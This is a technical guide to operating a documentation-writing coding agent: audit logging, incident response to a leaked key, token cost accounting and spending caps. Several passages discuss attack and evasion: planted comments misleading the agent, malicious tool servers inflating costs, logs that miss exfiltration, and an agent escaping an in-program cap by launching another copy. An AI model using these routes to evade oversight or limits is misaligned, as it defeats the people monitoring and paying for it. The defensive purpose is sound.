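The audit log for a company's whole GitHub account shows Copilot's actions over the last 180 days, with the session and the person who started it, according to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*. To see the prompts and the model's responses as well, a company needs a newer feature. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) explains that companies that manage their employees' GitHub accounts can continuously send this data to an outside log system. Without streaming, they can retrieve only the last 48 hours of it. The AI Security Institute noticed its agents' attacks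 three days after the first one, so a 48-hour limit would have prevented it from retrieving the earliest prompts.

### GitLab's three kinds of evidence

Suppose the company wants to know whether the documentation agent's service account has read the billing project's code. GitLab separates three kinds of evidence, and only the third shows this directly.

**Membership** shows that the account is allowed to read the project. The project's member list is the best place to check, because some membership changes for GitLab's ready-made flows don't create an audit event.

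A session shows that a flow used the account and on whose behalf. The log of the session's pipeline job lists the commands the flow ran, which may include copying a repository. According to GitLab's *Sessions*, GitLab deletes a session 30 days after its last activity.

When a flow requests **data access** through GitLab's REST interface, an audit event named `api_request_access_with_scope` records the request's method and path. These events don't cover git operations or GraphQL, GitLab's other interface for programs, so a flow could clone the billing repository without creating one. The events also appear only in the log for the entire GitLab installation, which GitLab.com customers can't open.

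A company can close part of this gap by sending audit events to an outside log system. GitLab's *Audit event schema and examples* says this stream can include pushes, pulls and clones by signed-in users. The events include the number of bytes transferred, which helps distinguish a full clone from a small update. GitLab records no event when someone downloads a public project without signing in.

GitLab also has AI audit events, still in beta, which can record a session's prompts, responses and tool calls. GitLab's *Audit AI events* says that storage is off by default, and that switching it on after an incident doesn't recover earlier sessions. Some flows record only metadata, such as the time and tool names.

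With GitLab's composite identity, an audit event names the service account as the author and records the ID of the person the agent acted for in `human_author_id`. The company can find what agents did on people's behalf by searching for events that contain this field. Scheduled runs have no such person, so the company should search for their service account instead.

### What isolation hides from security software

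Claude Cowork's strong isolation made it hard for businesses' security teams to monitor what the agent was doing. Their endpoint detection and response software, which checks each computer for suspicious programs, showed the agent's virtual machine as a single process and not what was running inside it. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but says this isn't the same as live monitoring.

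Even a complete log may not reveal an attack. Anthropic notes that when a malicious file causes an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool outputs before the model reads them, although this takes time and doesn't catch everything.

The documentation agent is easier to monitor because it should contact only one model provider and change a few pages. The proxy can therefore flag any other host, or unusual token use, without many false alarms.

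### Stopping a run

GitHub's *Responding to a security incident* advises against a long investigation at the start. If the company can't quickly rule out a false alarm, it should treat the problem as real. For an agent, this order works well:

1. Stop the job.
2. Revoke the run's access token.
3. Disable the trigger.
4. Close the run's merge requests.
5. Examine the logs.

**Stopping the job can take longer than expected.** GitHub's *Workflow cancellation reference* says the runner first signals a program to stop, then kills it if it is still running after ten seconds. But a job or step with the condition `if: always()` keeps running. GitHub (2023) added a "force-cancel" request that ignores such conditions, for runs that don't respond to an ordinary cancellation. If the company uses staged writes, it should test beforehand whether cancelling the run also stops the job that opens the merge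 request.

In Copilot, "Stop session" ends the run but keeps any commits the agent has already pushed, according to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*. On GitLab, the person who started a cancelled session can retry it with the same prompt, so someone should warn them not to.

**The access token that GitHub Actions or GitLab gives a job expires when the job ends.** Other credentials remain valid. Revoking one that a live service depends on can cause an outage, so GitLab advises assessing the effects first. A company can avoid this risk by giving the agent credentials that nothing else uses. If the agent has leaked a GitHub personal access token, anyone who has the token can revoke it through GitHub's API without waiting for the owner.

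**After a bad run is stopped, the trigger can start another with the same problem.** At 50 runs a day, a new run starts about every half hour. If a planted comment in the code misled the agent in the first run, it can do so again in the next. Disabling only the agent's workflow stops new runs while the developers' own tests continue.

Closing a merge request keeps people from merging it by mistake but leaves its branch in place. The company should also cancel any pipeline the request started. GitHub recommends deleting branches that contain malicious code, and saving copies of the affected files and logs as evidence before any clean-up.

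### What can't be undone

Reverting a change adds a new commit that undoes it. This works well for a bad page in the manual, because rebuilding the website restores the old text. It doesn't work for a secret, which stays in git's history.

Removing the secret from the repository's history is possible but difficult. According to GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository*, the old commit can survive in other people's clones and forks, GitHub's cached pages, and merge requests that refer to it. A colleague with an old clone can bring the secret back by running `git pull` and then `git push`. Rewriting history usually removes commit signatures too, so the company would lose some of its proof of which commits came from Copilot.

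GitHub says to revoke or replace a leaked secret first, and notes that this may be enough. This is usually true for a key or password. Rewriting the repository's history makes more sense for information that nobody can replace, such as a customer's medical records.

The company also can't take back published text once people have read it, and it can't always reverse a deployment, the process that puts a new version into use. By the time someone reverts the code, the new version may have altered a database, or customers may have installed it. The documentation agent's deployments only update a website, but readers may already have followed a harmful instruction there. In that case, the company should publish a correction as well as restore the page.

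### A secret found after two hours

Suppose the documentation agent runs on GitHub Agentic Workflows in a private repository. It opens a merge request at 10:00, and at noon a writer notices a working AWS key in an example command in `docs/setup.md`.

The run has ended and its access token has expired, so the urgent task is to cancel the AWS key and issue a new one to the programs that need it. Someone also disables the workflow, because about four more runs will have started since 10:00 and may have copied the same key. The team then saves the patch and the logs, cancels any pipeline still running on the branch, closes the merge request and deletes the branch. Nobody should paste the key into the company's chat, where more people and perhaps other agents could read it.

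Now the team can examine what happened:

| Question | Where to look | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the agent find the key? | the agent's log, and a search of the company's code | the file may have changed since |
| Did the agent try to contact an unexpected host? | the firewall's `access.log` | shows hosts but not content |
| Is the key in other text from this run? | `safe-output-items.jsonl` | someone has to read each item it lists |
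| Did later runs copy the key? | the patches of those runs | none, if the company keeps them |
| Did a pipeline print the key? | the logs of pipelines on that branch | show only what programs printed |
| Who cloned or fetched the repository? | git events in the audit log | depend on the GitHub plan, and may be gone after seven days |
| Has anyone used the key? | CloudTrail, AWS's own log | doesn't record every read of a stored file by default |

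The first answer determines how far back to look. If the agent copied the key from a test file that a developer committed in March, everyone with access to the repository has been able to read it since then. The merge request added only two hours to that exposure. GitLab advises recording when a credential became exposed and when it stopped working, and the team should check CloudTrail for the whole period in between.

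The git events may not be available. GitHub's *Investigation tools for security incidents* says that companies on the Free and Team plans can't see them. On Enterprise Cloud, they are available for only seven days unless the company streams them elsewhere. Even when the events are available, they can't rule out a copied key, because someone could have copied it from the merge request's page in a browser. CloudTrail is more useful because it can show use of the key no matter how someone obtained it.

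If CloudTrail shows activity nobody recognises, the team also has to search the AWS account for new users and keys, which an intruder could use to return after the company cancels the old key. If it doesn't, the team removes the key from the file where the agent found it, fixes the scan that should have caught it before the push, and only then turns the workflow back on.

If a key leaks in a public repository, the team should assume that someone has copied it, as happened to Together AI. GitLab can report some kinds of leaked credentials to the companies that issued them, which can then revoke them automatically. This is faster than waiting for a writer to notice the leak, but it works only if a scanner recognises the secret and the issuer takes part.

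## How are tokens and their cost measured for one task?

The cost of a run depends little on how much the agent writes. The company can pay for nearly two million tokens even if the documentation agent corrects only three sentences.

### Why an agent uses far more tokens than it writes

A model keeps no data between calls (a call is one request and its answer). Anthropic explains that Claude Code therefore sends the whole conversation with every request, including its standing instructions, the files the agent has read and every earlier answer. Requests usually also include descriptions of the agent's tools. According to GitHub (2026), a server that offers 40 tools can add 10 to 15 KB of descriptions to every request, even if the agent uses only two of the tools.

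Suppose a run takes 30 calls. The first call sends 20,000 tokens, and each later one sends 3,000 more than the call before, because the conversation now includes the last answer and the tool's result. Each answer is 600 tokens. The last call sends 107,000 tokens. Over the whole run, the agent program sends 1,905,000 tokens and gets 18,000 back.

This makes long runs disproportionately expensive. If the agent needed 60 calls instead of 30, it would send about 6.5 million tokens, more than three times as many.

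### Token classes and the cost formula

Most of each request repeats the one before. With prompt caching, the provider keeps text it has already processed and charges less for it when the next request starts with the same text. According to Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026), caching is what makes long-running agents feasible. With caching, a bill can contain four classes of token at different prices. The prices below are illustrative.

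| Class | What it covers | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | text the provider processes without storing it | $3.00 |
| Cache write | text the provider processes and stores for later calls | $3.75 |
| Cache read | stored text that a later call reuses | $0.30 |
| Output | everything the model writes, including its reasoning | $15.00 |

Reasoning is the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. Anthropic bills it as output, and some models may use tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a single request by default. In the example, another 2,000 reasoning tokens per call would add $0.90 to the run.

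The cost of a run is the sum over all its calls:

```
cost = sum over calls of
         fresh input  × price of fresh input
       + cache writes × price of cache writes
       + cache reads  × price of cache reads
       + output       × price of output
```

Each call is priced at the rates of the model that answered it, so calculating the cost of a run that uses a cheaper model for some of its work requires more than one price list.

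With perfect caching, the provider stores each piece of text once, and every later call reads it from the cache:

| | Without caching | With perfect caching |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 1,905,000 tokens, $5.72 | none |
| Cache writes | none | 107,000 tokens, $0.40 |
| Cache reads | none | 1,798,000 tokens, $0.54 |
| Output | 18,000 tokens, $0.27 | 18,000 tokens, $0.27 |
| **Total** | **$5.99** | **$1.21** |

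A token total is hard to interpret without a breakdown into these classes. The cached run used 1.9 million tokens including cache reads and 125,000 without them. AWS plans for about 200,000 tokens per task but doesn't separate the classes, so its figure doesn't show whether its tasks are larger or smaller than this one.

### When the cache doesn't work

Real runs cost more than the perfect case. In one of GitHub's own workflows, cache reads made up 82% to 83% of the input, compared with 94% in the example. With GitHub's share of cache reads, the example run would cost about $1.99 if the provider wrote all the remaining input to the cache.

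The provider compares each request with stored text, starting from the beginning, and counts everything after the first difference as new. Switching models mid-run makes the provider process the whole conversation again, because each model has its own cache. A subagent, a second agent that the first one starts for part of the job, also begins with its own cache.

When a company pays through an API key, Claude Code's cache expires by default after five minutes without use. If the agent spends six minutes building the manual before its 20th call, that call has to store 77,000 tokens instead of 3,000, which adds about $0.26, a fifth of the run's cost. Anthropic also offers a one-hour cache at a higher price for writes. At an illustrative $6 per million tokens, it would add $0.24 to every run, so it saves money only if most runs contain such a pause.

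A longer cache wouldn't save much between runs. Runs are about half an hour apart, so the five-minute cache has usually expired before the next one. A one-hour cache would still be available, but Claude Code's opening messages list recent commits, and the documentation agent runs only after a new commit, so the list changes each time. The provider could reuse only the text before that list.

The proxy that holds the model key can also undo the saving if it strips `cache_control`, the field Claude Code uses to mark text for caching. The provider still answers without an error, but it bills the whole conversation as fresh input on every call, and the run costs $5.99 again. The company can catch this by checking the log of its first run through a new proxy. From the second call on, cache reads should be much larger than cache writes.

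### Assigning each call to a task

One task can take several runs. The documentation agent may crash and start again, or revise its page after a writer comments on it, and a second model may review the patch. The company should create an identifier for the task when the trigger fires and attach it to every model call made for that task. Otherwise it will know only the cost of the first attempt, not the total for the change.

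In AWS's design, the agent adds a line with the task's identifier to each commit message, so anyone can later look up what a merged change cost. A second line gives the prompt version, which helps show whether new instructions made the agent more expensive.

Claude Code can label its own measurements. It exports them through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running software. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, it adds whatever labels the company chooses to every record. Two more lines in the documentation agent's `docker` command switch the measurements on and set the labels:

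```
  -e CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY=1 \
  -e OTEL_RESOURCE_ATTRIBUTES="task.id=docs-812,attempt=2" \
```

The company also has to choose an exporter and a destination for the records. The records show whether each call came from the main agent, a subagent or a background job such as summarising the conversation.

Claude Code doesn't pass these settings on to the programs it starts, so if the agent runs a script that calls a model, the script's calls won't have the label. The credential proxy can label these calls if the pipeline starts a separate proxy for each run and gives it the task's identifier. The container's traffic can only leave through that proxy, so every call is attributed to the task, whichever program made it. The agent also can't change the label.

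A reviewing model usually runs in a different job, which needs the same identifier. GitHub Agentic Workflows groups related runs into what GitHub's *Cost Management* calls an "episode". An episode can include the coordinating run, the runs that do the work and any follow-ups. Figures for single runs help find the expensive one, and the episode total gives the cost of the whole task.

### Where to measure

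A company can get token and cost figures from the agent program, from a gateway between the agent and the model provider (here, the credential proxy), or from the provider's bill.

| Source | Finest breakdown | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | each call, with the subagent that made it | estimated prices, double counting, data lost in a crash |
| Gateway | each call, from any program that uses the gateway | estimated prices, no record of calls that go around it |
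| Provider's bill | model, date and API key | no task identifiers |

#### The agent's own report

Claude Code reports the total cost in dollars at the end of each run, in a field named `total_cost_usd`. It calculates this figure from a price list that comes with the program. Anthropic's *Track cost and usage* warns that the figure can differ from the bill, for example when prices have changed or the installed version doesn't recognise the model. Anthropic advises against charging customers based on this field.

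The token counts are easy to misread:

- The field named `usage` leaves out subagents. `modelUsage` includes them and lists each model separately.
- Each message during the run has an output count, but Claude Code fills it in before the model has written the answer. The real number appears only in the final result.
- When the agent uses several tools at once, several messages repeat the same input count. A script that adds them all up counts the call more than once.

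Resumed sessions can also be double counted. Suppose the first run costs $1.21, and resuming the session so the agent can respond to a reviewer costs another $0.40. The second report shows $1.61 because it includes the earlier spending, so adding the two reports gives $2.82. Versions before 2.1.277 restarted the count from zero, so a script written for an old version may overcount after an upgrade.

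After a crash, the final report may show zero for everything. The company can recover the main agent's input and cache tokens from earlier messages, but not its output tokens or any tokens its subagents used.

Claude Code exports its token and cost totals once a minute by default, and Anthropic notes that it loses whatever it hasn't sent if something kills the process. Runs that hit the pipeline's time limit often end that way, so the gaps will tend to be in the longest and most expensive runs. The documentation agent's container has no network connection, so its measurements won't arrive unless the company gives them a route through the proxy. The agent will work normally without that route, and by default Claude Code doesn't show export errors unless the company sets `CLAUDE_CODE_OTEL_DIAG_STDERR=1`.

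#### The gateway

When GitHub started measuring its workflows in April 2026, Claude, Copilot and Codex each wrote their logs in a different format, and some records were incomplete. All their requests already went through GitHub's credential proxy, so GitHub made the proxy count the tokens. The proxy now writes one line per call to `token-usage.jsonl`, with the model, the time and the number of tokens in each class.

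A gateway is the best source for the cost of a task, because it doesn't depend on the agent program finishing properly. It still converts tokens to money using a price list, which may be out of date or leave out a discount the company has negotiated. A gateway can also make the agent's own count wrong. Before version 2.1.214, Claude Code counted some calls two or more times when the provider or a gateway reported usage in several parts during one answer.

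Companies that combine data from several tools also have to check how each one defines "input". According to Coralogix's *Span attribute inventory*, the input count in the OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI includes tokens read from the cache. Anthropic's interface reports cache reads separately from input. If someone prices all 1,905,000 input tokens in the example as fresh and then adds the cache reads, the $1.21 run appears to cost $6.52.

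The naming conventions for token counts are also still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends names for cache reads and writes. Greptime (2026) dates those names to version 1.40 and the one for reasoning tokens to version 1.41, so older tools may not record them. In April 2026 OpenTelemetry still listed its description of a model call as "Development". Claude Code mostly uses its own names, such as `cache_read_tokens`. A company that builds its reports on the standard names will probably need to translate other names into them, and to check the translation after updates.

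#### The provider's bill

Only the bill shows what the company owes. Anthropic's *Cost and Usage Reporting in the Claude Console* describes breakdowns by model, date and API key. None of these identifies a task, but giving the documentation agent its own key at least separates its spending from the rest.

The company can then compare that key's monthly total with the sum of the gateway's records. A gap of more than a few percent suggests an outdated price list or missing calls. It could also mean that somebody else is using the key.

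### Usage reports on GitHub and GitLab

GitHub Agentic Workflows reports cost in AI Credits, each worth one US cent, according to GitHub's *Effective Tokens replaced by AI Credits* (2026). This command, adapted from GitHub's *Billing*, lists the credits and pipeline minutes of the last five runs:

```
gh aw logs docs-agent --last 5 --json \
  | jq '.per_run_breakdown[] | {run_id, aic, action_minutes}'
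```

Older reports use Effective Tokens, a weighted count in which a cache read counts as a tenth of a fresh input token and an output token counts as four. If the model is expensive, the reports multiply the total by a further factor. The weights only approximate real prices. The example run comes to 358,800 Effective Tokens, or $1.08 at the price of fresh input, which is about 11% below its cost at real prices.

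The company pays for pipeline minutes separately from the model. GitHub estimates that each job needs about a minute and a half of set-up on top of its own work, and it rounds each job's time up to a full minute. A workflow with several short jobs can therefore use more minutes than the agent spends working.

Who pays for the model depends on the agent. With Claude or Codex, the charge goes to the company's account with Anthropic or OpenAI. With Copilot, the charge goes to the company only if it turns on central billing and gives the workflow the `copilot-requests: write` permission. Otherwise, the workflow uses one person's access token, and its usage counts against that person's Copilot allowance along with their own. GitHub recommends using a dedicated service account to track what each workflow spends.

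In *Consumption and FinOps*, a developer who publishes as rshade explains why they don't use a tool that posts each run's cost on its merge request, where reviewers can see it. The tool multiplies tokens by a fixed price list, so its dollar figure reflects list prices rather than what Copilot actually charges.

Anthropic points out that running Claude Code in a GitLab pipeline also has two costs, the runner's compute minutes and the model provider's charge for tokens. The company can match the two if it includes GitLab's job number among the labels on the agent's records.

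### Cost per merged merge request

Suppose the documentation agent makes ten runs at $1.21 each, or $12.10 in total. In two of them it finds that the manual is already correct and stops. It opens eight merge requests, and people merge six.

| Cost per | Calculation | Result | Useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| run | $12.10 ÷ 10 | $1.21 | predicting the bill from the number of triggers |
| merge request | $12.10 ÷ 8 | $1.51 | estimating what each proposal costs before review |
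| merged merge request | $12.10 ÷ 6 | $2.02 | comparing agents, models or prompts |

The last figure is the most useful for deciding whether the agent is worth its cost, because it spreads the cost of failed and rejected work over the changes the company kept. It makes the documentation agent look slightly worse than it is, since the agent was right to change nothing in two of its runs. The company should report those runs separately from failures. If there are many, a cheap script could detect irrelevant code changes and save the cost of running the agent on them.

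These figures exclude the cost of the pipeline and the reviewers. Assuming each review takes ten minutes at $60 an hour, the eight reviews cost $80, which raises the cost of each merged merge request from $2.02 to $15.35. Cutting tokens is therefore worthwhile only if the proposals stay as good. A model at half the price would raise the cost per merged request to $17.21 if it led to just one fewer merge.

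The count of merge requests should come from the hosting service. Claude Code has its own counter, but it goes up only when the agent itself opens the request. With staged writes, a separate job opens the request, so the agent's counter stays at zero.

The company also has to wait before it calculates costs, because the documentation agent's merge requests can stay open for 14 days. Last week's runs will look expensive only because nobody has merged their results yet. It is better to group runs by the week they started and leave out any week whose runs still have open requests.

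An agent's average cost per run can rise because its tasks have become larger, even if it is no less efficient. After GitHub tried to reduce the cost of a workflow that checks merge requests, the average cost rose by 5%, but the share of runs on large merge requests had also risen from 39% to 65%. GitHub therefore also tracks the number of calls per run and the tokens per call. If the number of calls stays constant while the tokens per call fall, the workflow has probably become more efficient, but if both fall, it may just be doing less.

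GitHub found no good way to measure tokens per piece of correct work, because its logs don't show whether the result was right. A merge shows only that somebody accepted the change. For the manual, the company could stop counting a merge request as merged if someone reverts or corrects the page within three months of the merge.

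## How much do tasks vary in cost, and how can spending be capped?

The documentation agent's $1.21 run is only an example. Real runs vary widely in cost, even when the same agent repeats the same task, so the average cost is a poor spending limit.

### How much runs vary

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each task is a real GitHub issue with tests that show whether a patch works. Every model attempted every task four times. On average, the most expensive of a task's four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Across tasks, the most expensive took about 7 million more tokens than the cheapest.

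In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran one newer model, Kimi K3, 2,700 times on only five tasks from the same benchmark. The cost of repeated runs with identical settings typically varied by a factor of 1.34, so about two-thirds of runs cost between 75% and 134% of the typical run. With that much variation, the most expensive of four runs would cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest (my calculation), so the two studies roughly agree on how much costs ordinarily vary between runs.

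Smékal's five tasks had median costs between $0.11 and $1.16. Published costs for real merge requests are rare. AWS estimates $0.45 to $1.10 per task, including computing time. GitHub prints the cost of an agent's work under some of its release notes, and one set cost 111.2 AI Credits, or $1.11.

The studies differ on which tokens cost the most. Bai and colleagues found that cache reads were the largest cost at every stage of Claude Sonnet 4.5's work. In Smékal's runs, output was 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost. Prices differ between models, and 96% of the input in Smékal's runs came from the cache, which made input unusually cheap. A company should check how its own spending divides between input and output before trying to save money by shortening what the agent reads. Making fewer calls saves both input and output.

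### Does more spending bring more success?

Spending more on a single run mostly doesn't make it more likely to succeed. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost, success rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Models also used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under 0.5 million tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2, an older relative of Smékal's model. The models seem unable to reliably detect when they can't solve a task. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark of harder coding tasks, likewise found that many long runs consisted of repeated exploration and failed repairs.

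Starting a task again can help. In *FC-SWE* (2026), a model solved 27.9% of tasks in one attempt, using 2.36 million tokens per task. With up to eleven attempts, it solved 61.1%, using 14.5 million per task. But the returns fell quickly. By my calculation, the second attempt used about 20 million tokens for each additional task solved, and the eleventh used roughly 150 million.

The benchmark's tests checked every attempt, and only the failures were retried. No comparable test can detect errors in the documentation agent's page, so a person would have to read each attempt. For a manual, it is usually better to stop a failed run and find out what went wrong than to retry it automatically.

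### Can a company predict the cost of a task?

Models are bad at predicting their own costs. Bai and colleagues let each agent inspect the repository and then estimate how many tokens the task would take. The correlation between estimates and actual use was at most 0.39, where 1 would be perfect, and the estimates were consistently too low. Two of the models spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task itself.

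Human estimates of difficulty don't predict token use much better. Of the tasks that experts expected a programmer to finish in under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task expected to take over an hour.

A trial run gives a better estimate of a task's cost. When Smékal predicted the cost of each of five tasks from the costs of the other four, the prediction was typically off by 161%. A single trial run of the task, costing 11 cents, reduced the error to 36%. A spending limit still had to be 1.9 times the prediction to cover 90% of the settings tested. A trial run is useful for choosing between models' thinking settings on a job that repeats, but not for a page that the agent will correct only once, because the trial run would already correct it.

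The instructions also affect the cost. When Smékal cut full task descriptions down to short statements of what the user needs, the cost rose by 30% on average and by 115% on one task. Concrete examples of the required behaviour saved the most work. The documentation agent's prompt should therefore include the old and new names of the option, which a script can take from the merged change.

### Where to set the cap

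Suppose ten runs of the documentation agent cost $0.60, $0.80, $0.90, $1.00, $1.10, $1.20, $1.40, $1.70, $2.30 and $9.00. The first nine each produce a usable page, and the last gets stuck in a loop.

The mean cost per run is $2.00, but eight of the ten runs cost less than that. The median is $1.15, and the ninetieth percentile is $2.30, meaning nine of the ten runs cost $2.30 or less. The looping run accounts for 45% of the bill.

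| Cap per run | Runs stopped | Total cost | Cost per usable page |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.15, the median | 5 | $10.15 | $2.03 |
| $2.00, the mean | 2 | $12.70 | $1.59 |
| $2.30, the ninetieth percentile | 1 | $13.30 | $1.48 |
| $5.00 | 1 | $16.00 | $1.78 |
| none | 0 | $20.00 | $2.22 |

A cap at the median looks cheapest in total, but it discards four good pages. A cap at the ninetieth percentile, $2.30, looks best only because the calculation uses costs that the company couldn't have known beforehand. About one of the next ten runs would exceed that cap, and it might well be a good one. I would set the cap at $5.00, about twice the ninetieth percentile. That costs $2.70 more in this example, which is worth paying to avoid stopping a good run that happens to be long.

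GitHub suggests using the cost of the most expensive recent run as a conservative cap, and its example looks at the last five runs. If the agent's work doesn't change, the next run has a one-in-six chance of costing more than any of those five. At 50 runs a day, the cap would stop about eight of them, so the company should base it on more runs and add a margin.

### Where a cap acts

| Cap | What enforces it | What can get past it |
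|---|---|---|
| Turns (rounds of request and answer) | usually the agent program | a few very large turns, or a script that calls a model itself |
| Time | the pipeline | many calls made at once |
| Tokens or money per run | best done by the credential proxy | calls already under way |
| Money per day | a check when a run starts | runs already under way, and exempt triggers |
| Money per month | the hosting service or model provider | one bad day that uses the whole month's allowance |

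A limit inside the agent program is the easiest to evade. An agent that can run commands could start a second copy of the program without the limit, perhaps only as a convenient way to divide the work. The credential proxy would still count the second copy's calls.

Even a proxy can't stop spending exactly at the cap, because the cost of a call is known only when the response arrives. Near the end of the example run, a call made after the cache has expired costs about $0.41, so ten sub-agents each making one at the same time could overshoot the cap by about $4. The proxy should therefore also limit how many calls a run can make at once.

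#### GitHub

GitHub's *AI Credits Specification* (2026) sets two default limits for GitHub Agentic Workflows. The firewall that carries the agent's requests stops a run at 1,000 credits ($10), and each workflow may use 5,000 credits ($50) in any 24 hours. Neither suits the documentation agent. The first wouldn't have stopped the $9 loop, and at $1.21 a run, the agent would reach the second after about 41 of its 50 daily runs. These settings fit better:

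```yaml
max-ai-credits: 500
max-daily-ai-credits: 12000
timeout-minutes: 20
```

With a $5 cap, the ten runs cost an average of $1.60, so 50 runs a day would cost $80. A daily limit of $120 leaves $40 to spare. GitHub already limits the agent's part of the job to 20 minutes by default, according to its *Rate Limiting Controls*.

The June specification exempted several kinds of run from the daily limit, including manual runs and those triggered by a comment or label. GitHub has since made the limit a hard stop and applied it to runs triggered by comments and labels. A company should test whether manual runs are still exempt.

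GitHub's *Governance* explains how to set default limits for a whole company, one organisation or one repository. A value in the workflow file overrides all of them, and `-1` switches a limit off, so anyone who can get a change to that file merged can remove the cap. An example in the guide sets the default per run to `5M` credits. In the specification, `M` means a million, which would make the cap $50,000, so nobody should copy the example without checking it.

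According to GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026), budgets for individual users don't apply when a workflow bills the organisation, so a company that relies on them may wrongly think its spending is capped. Budgets for cost centres, which group organisations for billing, do apply.

Copilot's command-line agent has its own limit, `--max-ai-credits`. GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026) says the limit covers sub-agents and background work. It is a soft limit, because Copilot finishes the answer it is writing before stopping. GitHub recommends setting the limit above 30 credits, since most calls cost more than 20.

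#### GitLab and Claude Code

InfoQ (2026) reports that since GitLab 18.11 a company can set a hard monthly limit for its whole subscription and separate monthly limits for individual users. GitLab also counts service accounts as users of credits, so the company should check which limit applies to the documentation agent's account. GitLab's Flex plan has no limit by default. GitLab's *Flex dashboard* says that when a capped feature reaches its limit, only that feature stops, and an administrator can raise the cap during the month.

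None of these limits stops one expensive run early in the month. For Claude Code in a GitLab pipeline, Anthropic recommends limiting the number of turns with `--max-turns`, the job's running time with `timeout`, and the number of jobs that run at once. A spending limit at the credential proxy would cover the remaining gap.

### What should happen at the cap

Stopping a run too early can waste more than it saves. Smékal first limited runs to 60 turns, which cut off 112 of them. When he repeated those runs with a limit of 120, 108 finished. The higher limit helped so often because agents could solve nearly all of these tasks given enough time. On a task the agent can't do, the extra 60 turns would only increase the cost.

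*TestEvo-Bench* (2026) estimates how a tighter spending cap affects success. With a budget of $3 per task, Claude Code using Claude Opus 4.7 wrote successful tests for 70.6% of tasks. Counting every run that cost more than $1 as a failure reduced this to 44.2%. A real $1 cap might lower the success rate less, because the agent never worked under that cap and so had no chance to economise.

An agent does better when it is told its budget. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) gave Gemini 3 Flash a limit of 50 tool calls on SWE-bench Verified. Showing the model how much of the budget remained raised the share of tasks it solved by 18.6 percentage points, at a similar cost. According to *Scrouting* (2026), the low-budget version of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, doesn't tell the agent about its limit of 50 calls and $2, and submits whatever changes exist when the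 limit is reached.

Submitting the unfinished patch makes sense in a test, where it might earn a point. In a manual, it could leave the old option name on half the pages and the new one on the rest. I would have the documentation agent's cap work like this:

1. At 80% of the budget, the agent program tells the model to finish the page it is editing and stop.
2. At 100%, the proxy refuses further calls and the pipeline stops the container.
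3. The pipeline saves the patch with the run's logs but doesn't open a merge request.
4. A person gets a message with the cost, the number of calls and the last few commands, and decides whether to continue from the saved patch, do the rest by hand or drop the task.

Microsoft's TokenOps, a tool for controlling agents' spending, similarly tries to steer a run before halting it, because stopping a legitimate run causes the outage that the control is meant to prevent. After a halt, it refuses every further call until an operator resumes the run. Otherwise, an agent program that automatically retries refused calls could continue as soon as the limit resets.

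### When someone else spends the money

An outsider can cost a company money without stealing anything, either by starting runs or by making them longer.

If an agent starts whenever someone opens an issue, a stranger can start a hundred runs by opening a hundred issues. GitHub Agentic Workflows can limit how often each user starts a run, but by default this exempts people with write access, so it doesn't help if an attacker takes over a colleague's account. An attacker with several accounts can also get around a per-user limit. The daily limit still caps spending, but an attacker can use up the day's budget to switch the agent off for everyone. With GitHub's defaults, that takes five runs at $10 each.

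Agents can also start each other. GitHub prevents the simplest loops by ignoring events that its own automation account causes, but that protection may not apply if the company supplies a separate access token so that the agent's merge requests start a pipeline. The documentation agent could also restart itself, though harmlessly, because merging a page counts as a merged change. Its trigger should ignore changes that affect only `docs/`.

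Making a run longer takes more skill. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), Zhou, Zheng and colleagues built a malicious tool server, a program that offers tools to an agent. They got six models to make long chains of unnecessary tool calls by changing only the text the models read. The cost per request rose by up to 658 times, but the models still completed the user's task, so the user had no obvious reason to complain.

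A coding agent is unlikely to see a multiplier that large. The attacked conversations passed 60,000 tokens, while the documentation agent's ordinary conversation grows to 107,000, so the original requests must have been very short. A six- to sevenfold increase in tokens may be more realistic. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) reports that increase from Clawdrain, an attack through a malicious add-on for an agent called OpenClaw. At seven times the usual cost, the example run would come to about $8.50, so it would hit the $5 cap.

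The weakness seems common. *Persistent Billable State* also describes a study that tested 20 open-source agents, 16 of which had flaws that let an attacker exhaust resources (36 flaws in total). The documentation agent uses no outside tool servers, so it avoids the tool-server attack, but text planted in the code could still make it run a long search.

### Token counts as a warning sign

Unusual token counts have revealed faults. GitHub has an agent that checks the token use of its other workflows every day and reports odd runs, such as one that takes 18 turns instead of the usual four. In one workflow, a wrong line in the settings blocked a command the agent needed, so the agent spent 64 turns reading source code to work out what the command would have output. In another, the agent called a tool for searching repositories 342 times in one run, although the job only required looking at local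 files.

A company can often spot a stuck agent by its number of refused actions before the problem appears in the bill. GitHub Agentic Workflows has a setting that stops a run after repeated refusals, though only for one version of Copilot, according to pkg.go.dev, a site that documents Go software. A company using another agent could add the same rule to its proxy.

The alarm also goes off when nothing is wrong, for example when a large merge request takes more tokens to check. An alert at the ninetieth percentile would fire about five times a day for the documentation agent, and people would soon ignore it. Comparing each run with others that handled a similar amount of changed code should give fewer false alarms.

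GitHub's examples are all accidents, so they don't show how many hijacked runs a token alarm would catch. An alarm would probably catch an agent that works on an attack for hours, as Mythos 5 did.

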